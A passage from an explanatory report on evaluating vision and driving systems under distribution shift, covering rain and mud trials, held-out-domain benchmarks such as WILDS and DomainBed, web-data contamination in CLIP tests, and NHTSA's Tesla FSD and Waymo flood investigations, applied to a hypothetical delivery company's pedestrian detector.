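| Lane-keeping assistance | Left the lane in 69% of runs |

The precision of these rates depends on the number of runs. Four collisions in 12 runs give a rate of 33% with a 95% interval of about 10–65%, while 40 in 120 give the same rate with an interval of about 25–43%. The lane-keeping figure should also be compared with dry runs of the same cars, because lane-keeping systems sometimes leave the lane in good weather too.

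The rain came from a nozzle that sprayed the windscreen, fed by a tank and a high-pressure pump in the back of the car, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. This tests the camera behind real water on the glass, which an altered image can only imitate. But the spray does not fill the air ahead of the car, produce reflections on the road or reduce the tyres' grip. With the friction values from the stop-sign study described earlier, the braking distance at 56 km/h is about 17 metres on dry asphalt and 50 metres on wet. Real rain could therefore cause more collisions than the trials did, even if the camera performed equally well.

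AAA also stamped windscreens with a mixture of bugs, dirt and water, which made only minor differences, The Apopka Voice reported. A thick smear in front of the camera could have a much larger effect than the pattern AAA stamped. All these cars are now at least five years old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### A Volkswagen in mud and low sun

A more recent trial combined altered sensor data with physical conditions on one street. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h on 450 metres of public road with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. For most of the study, the weather was good and software altered the live data before they reached the driving system. The software used 72 effects, 41 for the camera and 31 for lidar.

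The limit of 33 milliseconds per frame from Lambertenghi's earlier simulator tests also applied here. It ruled out five camera effects, including fog and rain, so the car never drove with either effect on its camera images. The car finished the route under just over half of the other 36 effects at their highest strength. A separate lidar-based driving system finished under only 4 of 20 effects at the highest strength, and most of its failures were collisions. It failed at every strength of a simplified lidar fog effect.

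Only the last experiment used physical conditions. The researchers compared the original camera-based driving network with a copy that had trained further on altered images. Each made three runs in each condition:

| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Retrained network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
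| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network completed 1 of 12 runs in difficult conditions, and the retrained network completed all 12. The wet road is the most informative case because no water was falling and the glass was clean, so only the look of the road and its surroundings had changed. The original network still failed two of its three runs there. Most rain drawn onto images leaves out this change.

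The difference between the networks is too large to put down to luck, and the researchers alternated them to keep the conditions similar. As in the earlier simulator tests, they did not compare them with a third copy trained further on unaltered images. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true completion rate as low as 74%, even if the runs were independent. The runs were not fully independent, since several may have shared the same mud or sun angle.

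Both networks were trained in autumn on the same street where the researchers tested them in winter. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that the route was less familiar because the parked cars had moved, but the curves and buildings were the same. The networks controlled only the steering, at a constant speed, and a run counted as complete if the car stayed on the road and avoided parked cars. The 12 successful runs therefore don't show whether the car would have stopped for a pedestrian.

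## Experiments with held-out places, cameras and datasets

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested their Volkswagen on the street where its driving networks had been trained. Other researchers have kept whole places, cameras or datasets out of training and measured how much worse the models did on them. Few of these experiments involve pedestrians, but the delivery company could copy their designs.

### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

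A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when something warm or moving passes. Its pictures all have nearly the same background, so a network can learn the background along with the animal. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 traps in the American Southwest. They trained on images from ten traps taken on even-numbered days and used the same traps' images from odd-numbered days as the in-domain test set. They used nine other traps for the held-out test set and the last one to decide when to stop training.

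The classifier named the wrong animal in 19% of images from familiar camera traps and 41% of images from new ones. Cropping each image to the animal removed most of the background and cut these rates to 8% and 20%. The gap roughly halved, but the error rate at new traps was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones, so the background explains only part of the gap.

Animal detection transferred to new camera traps better than species classification did. A detector's mean average precision fell from 77% at familiar traps to about 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident frame from each burst of pictures, it was about 85% at both. But at a threshold low enough to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of the detector's boxes were correct. A pedestrian detector with that many false detections could not be used to trigger a vehicle's brakes.

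Adding more images from the same camera traps helped only slightly, raising accuracy on cropped images from new traps from 80.6% with a quarter of the training images to 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training traps from two to ten also made little difference, which seems to contradict the advice to record in many places. However, Beery and her co-authors expected that training on far more than ten traps would narrow the accuracy gap between familiar and new traps.

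Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained on images from more than 200 camera traps in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real distribution shifts. Performance fell at new traps, by an amount that depended on the metric and on which traps were held out. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones, was 47.0% at familiar traps and 31.0% at new ones. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, but it was only 62.7% on another group of new traps, partly because fewer of the images there were empty.

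A different region has different animals as well as different backgrounds, and *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes collapses there. It proposes running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a small set of local images. *WildIng* (2026) combines the 2018 pictures with pictures from the Serengeti to study shifts between regions.

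### Cells on another day

In *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on images that differed increasingly from the training data, in controlled steps. Each of the 132,209 images in the dataset shows a mouse cell in which a fluorescent protein marks one of seven parts, and the classifier has to name the part. They trained on 41,456 images and divided the rest into four test sets. The table gives the errors of a neural network and of an older method that compares the textures of cells.

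| What differs from the training images | Test images | Error, network | Error, texture method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random selection) | 10,364 | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| Position on the same laboratory plates | 17,021 | 1.5% | 11.2% |
| Day, usually months later | 32,596 | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| Day and microscope | 30,772 | 5.4% | 25.6% |

The researchers intended the images from another microscope to be the most distant from the training data, yet the network made fewer errors on them than on images from other days, as did 22 of the 25 classifiers they tested. The three exceptions all used texture measurements. Both microscopes were the same model, which may be why changing the instrument did little harm. A robustness curve over these four sets would rise steadily for some classifiers and turn back down for others, so designers can't rely on their own idea of distance without testing it.

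The errors also clustered in a few classes. On images from the other microscope, classifiers built on the network found 68% of early endosomes (compartments that sort material entering the cell), compared with 99% on the random selection, but more than 97% of every other class. They mostly mistook early endosomes for the Golgi apparatus in these images, and for the endoplasmic reticulum in images from the other days. Lu and colleagues conclude that testing on one out-of-domain set may not be enough to call a classifier robust.

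### Collecting ImageNet again

A shift can appear even when researchers try to change nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process that produced ImageNet's standard test photographs. They collected pictures from the same website, with similar upload dates, and gave paid workers the same instructions for selecting them. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 new images, known as ImageNetV2. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

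Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance could account for only about one point with so many images. Overfitting to the old test set should have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had years of published scores to learn from, but those models tended to lose slightly less. New accuracy followed old accuracy closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 70% on the old set would have 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would have 68.6%. (*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation of this kind for other shifts too.)

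The remaining explanation was a difference between the two collections. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the models regained almost exactly their original accuracy. The way workers choose among correctly labelled pictures can apparently change a score by ten points. Two teams following the same instructions in the harbour town could therefore give the delivery company quite different miss rates.

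People usually photograph a chair upright, from a normal angle and in a place where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues avoided these habits by paying 5,982 workers to photograph household objects in their homes, with the room, camera angle and object's rotation chosen at random. A chair might lie on its back in a bathroom, for example. They kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. Six classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40–45% worse on those 113 than on ImageNet itself.

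*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes the test for giving the classifiers whole scenes with several objects, not just the labelled one, so clutter may explain part of the drop. Cropping to the labelled object would probably raise the scores, but cropping also helped at the familiar camera traps, so a fair comparison would crop the ImageNet pictures too.

Barbu and colleagues also tried to keep ObjectNet's images out of future training. They released no training set, forbade tuning models on the images, and put a one-pixel red border around each image for testers to remove. Anyone with access to a training collection can search it for the border to see whether ObjectNet has leaked into it.

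### A tumour test in five hospitals

In the best-known task in WILDS, a classifier predicts whether the centre of a small square image of stained lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The answer is yes for half the images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The images come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained on 302,436 images from three hospitals, used images from a fourth hospital to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, and kept those from the fifth for the final test. They trained the network ten times with different random seeds.

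| Source of the test squares | Squares | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Selection hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Test hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

The 23-point gap in accuracy between the training hospitals and the test hospital is probably larger than the usual drop at a new hospital. The in-domain squares come from the same slides as the training squares, and neighbouring squares can share two-thirds of their area, so leakage may have raised the in-domain accuracy of 93.2%. The researchers also picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive. The 84.9% accuracy at the selection hospital is also slightly inflated, because they stopped training when accuracy there peaked. All of these results come from only two new hospitals.

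Much of the accuracy loss at the test hospital came from its slides being unfamiliar rather than harder to read. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into training, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. In general, they recommend keeping the test images the same and changing the training images. On a task closer to pedestrian detection, drawing boxes around heads of wheat in overhead photographs, accuracy in the test countries was 63.3% when training included some images from those countries and 49.6% when it didn't.

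The delivery company could do the same with half of its harbour images. Suppose its detector misses 10% of pedestrians in familiar cities and 20% in the harbour. A second detector, trained on the same number of images but with some from the harbour, misses 16% of the same harbour pedestrians. Unfamiliarity then accounts for at least 4 of the 10 extra percentage points. If more harbour images don't reduce the other 6, people are probably harder to see in the harbour, and a better camera or a lower speed may help more than further training.

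For the tumour task, Koh and colleagues report that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue. Earlier researchers had closed the gap on a related version of the data by varying the colours of the training images. More general methods did not help. Koh and colleagues tried three that use the hospital labels during training, either to make the network treat hospitals alike or to improve its results at the worst one:

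| Method | Selection hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |

A developer who relied on the selection hospital would have chosen CORAL or IRM, the two that did worst at the test hospital.

These results come from networks of around 2020 trained only on the slides. A developer today would usually start from a network already trained on a much larger collection of images. WILDS also includes only shifts that caused large drops in performance. Koh and colleagues left out others that did not, including a shift between locations in the BDD100K driving videos. A new town may therefore reduce the delivery vehicle's performance much less than a new hospital reduced the tumour classifier's.

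### Choosing settings without seeing the test domain

Developers use validation images to choose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's weights. When a network will be used in a new domain, they have no validation images from that domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much the network's performance there depends on what developers use instead.

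Their test programme, DomainBed, contains seven datasets. One of them, PACS, consists of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, the procedure is:

1. Hide one domain, such as the sketches.
2. Train networks on the other domains with 20 randomly chosen settings.
3. Choose one setting by a fixed rule.
4. Score the chosen network on the hidden domain.
5. Repeat with each domain hidden in turn, and average the results.

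Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this for plain training and eight specialised methods. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, and compared three rules for choosing the settings. The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets.

| Images used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
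| Training domains, each left out of training in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Earlier papers had reported larger advantages, but they compared their methods with weaker versions of plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect their version did well because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully.

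Choosing settings with images from the hidden domain is not a valid test, and the researchers included it only for comparison. It raised plain training's accuracy on new camera traps from 47.2% to 52.7%. It can also change which method scores higher. In Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, a digit's colour is a clue to the answer, but the clue changes between domains. IRM, a method meant to ignore such clues, scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0% when the settings were chosen with images from the training domains. When they were chosen with images from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training scored 58.5%. Two research teams could therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions about IRM if neither explained how it chose the settings.

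Plain training scored 3.2 points lower when models were selected by leaving out each training domain in turn than when they were selected on held-back images from the training domains, although leaving domains out seems the best way to imitate a new domain. Most of this difference comes from the coloured digits. Without them, plain training averages 68.7% with domains left out and 69.5% with held-back images, and a gap that small is weak evidence against leaving domains out.

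The amount of training required is a stronger objection. If the delivery company hides one of its five cities, it has to train 80 networks to try 20 settings with each of the other four cities left out in turn, and then one more on all four. Repeating this for each of the five cities takes 405 networks, compared with 100 if the company chooses settings with held-back images from the training cities. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) notes that researchers rarely choose settings by leaving out domains because it takes so many experiments.

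Koh and colleagues found that validation images from a separate new domain generally worked at least as well as in-domain ones for choosing settings. They suggest this may be because WILDS has many domains, while DomainBed has a few that differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs. The differences between towns are more like those between hospitals than those between cartoons and photographs. The company therefore has good reason to choose settings using images from towns left out of training, but it should use several such towns, given the results when only one hospital was used for selection.

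DomainBed's results also show how earlier training can undermine a held-out test by exposing networks to the held-out type of image. For most datasets, including PACS, the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. When photographs were the held-out domain in PACS, plain training reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. Photographs may also be easier to classify, which could explain part of the gap.

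### What web-trained models have already seen

The training data for models trained on web images may include almost any familiar subject or style. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained to match images with captions using 400 million pairs from the web. It did unusually well on tests designed to be out-of-domain for ImageNet models, such as sketches of ImageNet's objects. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so researchers often study versions of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection whose larger editions contain billions of pairs.

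Fang and colleagues (2022) trained models in several ways to find the source of CLIP's robustness. They attributed it to the diversity of the training images and found that the captions and the training method contributed little. Their result leaves open whether training on diverse images helps a model handle new kinds of picture or whether the training images already included those kinds.

To test whether CLIP does well on out-of-domain images because it trained on similar ones, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed the LAION images most similar to the test images, until the remaining ones were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's training images are. A CLIP model trained on the rest did worse on some tests but still did well overall. In 2024 they removed whole styles, and models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent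 ability to handle new styles therefore came from having trained on them.

The two results are compatible because deleting the sketches closest to a test set leaves many others in the training data, and a model can still learn what sketches look like from those. The delivery company would make the same mistake if it removed near-copies of its foggy test images from training, kept the rest of the fog images, and then described fog as a new condition.

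Simulated fog has the same problem. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the LAION dataset for the effects used in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. A web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore be good at handling familiar conditions. That ability is useful in a vehicle, but the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar conditions.

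Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another changes its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. The task is to choose among 16 kinds of object, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. The team tested 58 vision models, two general models that accept both text and images (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 19 people. The table includes the model with the highest average and, for comparison, a version of the older ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

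| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Brightness checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (vision model) | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current general models perform. Still, the results differ from those of 2018, when people did far better than networks on unfamiliar distortions. The averages are somewhat uncertain because the published figures for two distortions are inconsistent. For example, one model's summary score on pictures covered with geometric shapes is 64%, but its scores at the five distortion strengths average only 12%.

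The low scores alone don't prove that the distortions are unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues chose them after finding that models coped well with simpler ones, and set the highest strength so that either people or a standard network could only guess. A separate measurement supports the claim that they are unfamiliar. When analysed by a CLIP network, the statistics of LAION-C's images were farther from LAION's than those of ImageNet-C were (about 70 against 40 on a standard distance scale).

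A model can also score well by using the background instead of the object. In one distortion, small image patches hide about 92% of the object at the highest strength, and some models still name it, apparently from the visible background. Relying on the background wouldn't help a delivery vehicle find a hidden pedestrian.

LAION-C's distortions are no longer unfamiliar to a model that has trained on them. Further training on the distortions raised one model's accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on pictures redrawn as short vertical lines. The dataset and code have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on these distortions.

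### Recordings made after the training cut-off

A company that buys a model trained on unknown images can't choose which images to hold out of training, but it can record new ones for testing. Images recorded after the date of the model's newest training data (its training cut-off) can't have been in that data. Keeping them private also keeps them out of the training data for later versions. The red border that marks ObjectNet's images offers less protection here, because the company can't search the supplier's training data for it.

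The company needs the cut-off date for every part of the system, including any pretrained network inside the detector. It should run the test on its own computers if possible. If the model runs only on the supplier's computers, every test sends the supplier a copy of the images, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping them or training on them. If an update has a cut-off date later than the recordings, they remain a fair test only if they stayed private.

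A recent picture may still be familiar to the model. A harbour street recorded this November may look like thousands of photographs online, and the model may have trained on older pictures of the same street. This doesn't matter if the company only wants to know the miss rate on that street, because the street will be just as familiar to the model when the vehicle makes deliveries there. But the result can't show how well the model would do in an unfamiliar place. To test that, the company would need pictures of a kind the web probably lacks, such as a newly built street filmed from 60 centimetres above the road through a scratched plastic cover.

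A model can score lower on new private photographs than on old public ones even if it has not memorised the public ones. Models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2's new pictures without having memorised the old ones. A better check for memorised test images is to compare the model's drop with that of a second model that certainly never trained on the public photographs. Suppose the purchased model misses 5% of pedestrians in the public set and 13% in the private one, while the second model misses 12% and 20%. Both lose 8 points, so the private pictures are probably harder. If the second model missed 12% in both sets, the company would have reason to suspect that the purchased model had already seen the public set.

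## Crash investigations and other evidence from deployed systems

The tests described so far used images that researchers collected or roads that they chose. Systems sold to the public also run in conditions that nobody chose, and some of their failures appear in crash reports. A US inquiry into Tesla, open since October 2024, concerns such crashes.

### Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, all reported under an order that requires manufacturers to tell the agency about certain crashes. Each happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered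 an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

The inquiry then covered 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer models, and nine incidents, with one death and one injury. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

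FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to alert the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions where the software missed the problem or gave the alert too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

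In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. The agency now describes it more narrowly, as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. By that definition, a car whose cameras are useless in fog has no defect if it warns the driver in time.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents had it been installed. That is a weak claim even for those three, since an update can affect a crash without preventing it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

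The document that closed the first stage of the inquiry, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), mentions another change, which Tesla described on an earnings call in April 2025. Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that keeps glare from impairing its cameras. Even if this works in glare, it should help less in fog, where most of the contrast is lost before the light reaches the camera.

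Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to Newsday's report on a separate inquiry into traffic violations. This argument has some force in fog, which the driver can see too, but less in glare, because low sun can overexpose a camera while a driver in sunglasses still sees the road well and has no reason to suspect a problem.

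### How early a warning has to come

The stopping-distance formula from the stop-sign study gives a braking distance of 53 metres for a car travelling at 100 km/h on dry asphalt, plus 28 metres for every second before the driver starts braking. If a supervising driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the warning and start braking, the car needs 123 metres to stop. The warning therefore has to come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. If the warning comes only one second before, the car hits the obstacle at full speed because the driver hasn't started braking.

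In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a warning issued only once the obstacle is visible comes too late, so the software has to react to the fog itself. It can't recognise fog from the number of objects it detects, because it may detect none on either an empty road or a road full of hidden cars.

Systems that warn drivers early also raise false alarms. Suppose the cameras' view is badly degraded in 100 of every million ten-second stretches of driving. Software that detects 95 of those 100, and raises a false alarm in one in a thousand of the rest, produces about 1,000 false alarms and 95 correct warnings. Drivers will probably learn to ignore the warnings. With a stricter threshold, the software might raise only 100 false alarms but detect only 60 of the degraded stretches. A manufacturer has a reason to choose the stricter threshold if it gets complaints about false alarms but none about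 missed warnings.

### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, contains 24 questions for Tesla. Several cover information that a good test report would include. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test sets for the degradation software, which threshold Tesla chose, and how many true and false alarms resulted. It also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with measures of severity such as visibility range. Distances reported at enough severity levels would form a robustness curve.

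Another question concerns three intervals in the warning process: from when the obscured area comes into view to when the software recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD hands over. Separating them matters because each delay has a different remedy. Better training data might shorten the first, while the second may depend on a decision about how long to wait before bothering the driver.

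NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks what Tesla gave up to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. It requests everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks whether 15 public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

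Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting and false alarms. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had published neither the answers nor a decision. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes 18 months, so this one would end in September 2027.

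### A Waymo car in floodwater

A driving system can also fail in severe weather even when it detects the hazard. *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that on 20 April 2026, after severe weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi slowed down and then drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt.

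Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The cars could have passed a test of the detector alone, since the fault lay in how the software responded to the detection. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate and updated their maps (NHTSA, 2026), which narrowed the operational design domain while the company worked on a permanent fix.

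### What crash reports leave out

One well-documented crash is enough to prove that a failure can happen in a finished product on a public road. It can also expose a condition that nobody listed. For example, the delivery company's table of winter hazards included neither airborne dust nor standing water.

A failure rate is much harder to get from crash reports, because it requires knowing how often the system encountered each condition. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in fog and 90 in clear weather. The crash rate in fog is 11 times the clear-weather rate if 1% of the driving was in fog, but the two rates are equal if 10% was. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather. Even with a complete answer, investigators could therefore calculate crashes per mile with FSD engaged, but not the rate in fog or glare.

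The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In the inquiry into traffic violations, Tesla needed extra time to review thousands of records by hand, according to Reuters' *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026). Glare is especially easy to miss in such records, because a crash on a sunny morning may be recorded as "clear weather".

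The count also depends on how the inquiry defines reduced visibility, which includes only conditions the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote in the NHTSA letter lists ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that wipers and headlights may clear. Many crashes on wet nights would therefore fall outside the inquiry, although the delivery company expected wet nights to be its largest source of misses.

People outside the agency know even less. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons two cars with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise the problem of redacted federal records. Without the reasons, outside researchers can't classify such crashes by condition.

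Even a perfect list of crashes would be a selected sample. Suppose 1,000 cars drive into fog that their cameras can't handle. The software warns 950 drivers in time and none of them crashes, but 9 of the other 50 do. Investigators would find that all nine crashes happened without a timely warning, even though the software worked 95% of the time. NHTSA's findings establish that Tesla's warnings can fail in common conditions, but the failure rate could fall anywhere in a wide range.

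Drivers also hide failures by correcting them. If a car fails to detect the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and the driver brakes in time 990 times, 10 crashes remain. If drivers become less attentive and catch only 980 of the failures, crashes double to 20 even though the software has not changed. The delivery vehicle has no driver to correct its failures, so a low crash rate with drivers supervising would be poor evidence that its detector is good enough.

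### From field failures to the next test set

The delivery company can close some of these gaps because it owns the vehicles and their logs. Suppose that during the first winter in the harbour town an attendant follows each vehicle and can stop it by remote control. Each stop is a disengagement, which is when a person takes over from the software or the software gives up control. The vehicles also log every blocked-camera warning.

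The company should record the hours spent in each condition as well as the events. If the vehicles run for 240 hours in low sun and the attendants intervene six times, the rate is 2.5 interventions per 100 hours. If they intervene sixty times in the other 11,760 hours, the rate is 0.5. Six is a small number, so the true rate in low sun could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 5.4, but even the lower figure exceeds the rate elsewhere. No interventions in 200 hours of fog would show only that the rate there is probably below 1.5 per 100 hours.

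For every event, the vehicle should save the images as the detector received them, along with the software version, the speed and the time since the last warning. NHTSA asks Tesla for most of these details about each crash. It also makes sense to keep one image a minute from the previous hour, because fifteen seconds of video will show a pedestrian stepping off the kerb but may be too short to show a lens misting over, which can take half an hour.

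The blockage log has the same weakness as Tesla's alerts, because it contains only the blockages that the software recognised. To find the others, staff have to look at images from random moments. If they check 2,000 images and find a badly dirty lens in 50, but the software flagged only 20 of those, then the software is missing about 60% of these cases. The company can also use the random images to update the weights it applies to its test results.

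Someone then has to watch the recordings and decide what went wrong. The detector may have missed the person, the blockage check may have missed the dirt, the warning may have come too late, or the vehicle may have responded badly to a correct warning, as in San Antonio. Only the first kind of failure belongs in a test set of single images. The others need video with timings or a trial with the whole vehicle. Interventions with the same cause, such as forty from one smear, count as one observation.

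Developers need the recordings of a failure to fix the fault, so the evaluator has to test with different recordings. For example, if attendants twice stop a vehicle in dust from a building site, the company can give both recordings to the developers, add dust to its list of conditions, and send a vehicle past other building sites on other days to collect images for the evaluator.

The evaluator's images of dust should include pedestrians whom the detector found as well as those it missed. Suppose the company instead builds a test from 100 pedestrians whom the current detector missed, so its miss rate is 100% by construction. A copy trained on the same data with a different random seed might miss only 60 of them, because some of the original misses could have gone either way. The copy would appear 40 points better, even if it missed just as many pedestrians on the street.

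## Does one kind of test predict another?

The delivery company can choose between several kinds of test, some much cheaper than others. If a cheap test, such as an in-domain test or simulated fog, reliably predicted the results on recordings from reserved towns or in real fog, the company could skip the recordings.

A cheap test that ranks five detectors correctly is good enough for choosing the best one. Most of the research is about rankings, but a company deciding whether a car may drive in fog with that detector needs the detector's actual miss rate in fog, which a ranking doesn't provide.

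### One line for hundreds of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's in-domain accuracy against its accuracy on images from elsewhere. With both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models, in-domain accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the same line.

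The same was true of simulated fog. On a collection of tiny photographs, models' accuracy on clear images explained 99% of the variation in their accuracy on foggy ones. The fog test therefore ranked the models almost exactly as the clear test had, so it was little help in choosing between them.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. The images of two classes form two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier separates the clouds along one direction. A new domain brings the clouds closer together and also pushes them in a random direction. In 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. The push therefore hardly affects any classifier, while the smaller gap affects all of them in the same way. If the gap shrinks to 70% of its original size, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, and an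 accuracy of 80% falls to about 72%.

This explanation fails when the new domain changes a feature that some classifiers use. For example, if a detector has learned to look for upright shapes on pale paving, dark cobbles remove the pale background it relies on, so the change is not random for that detector.

Even if accuracy on the two tests fell on a perfect line, the company would still need a reserved set, because it can draw the line for the harbour town only after testing many detectors on labelled images from there. No one could have worked out from the original ImageNet photographs alone how much accuracy models would lose on ImageNetV2. Once the company has the line, it can use the in-domain test to screen later versions and save the harbour images for the best of them.

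### Where the line breaks

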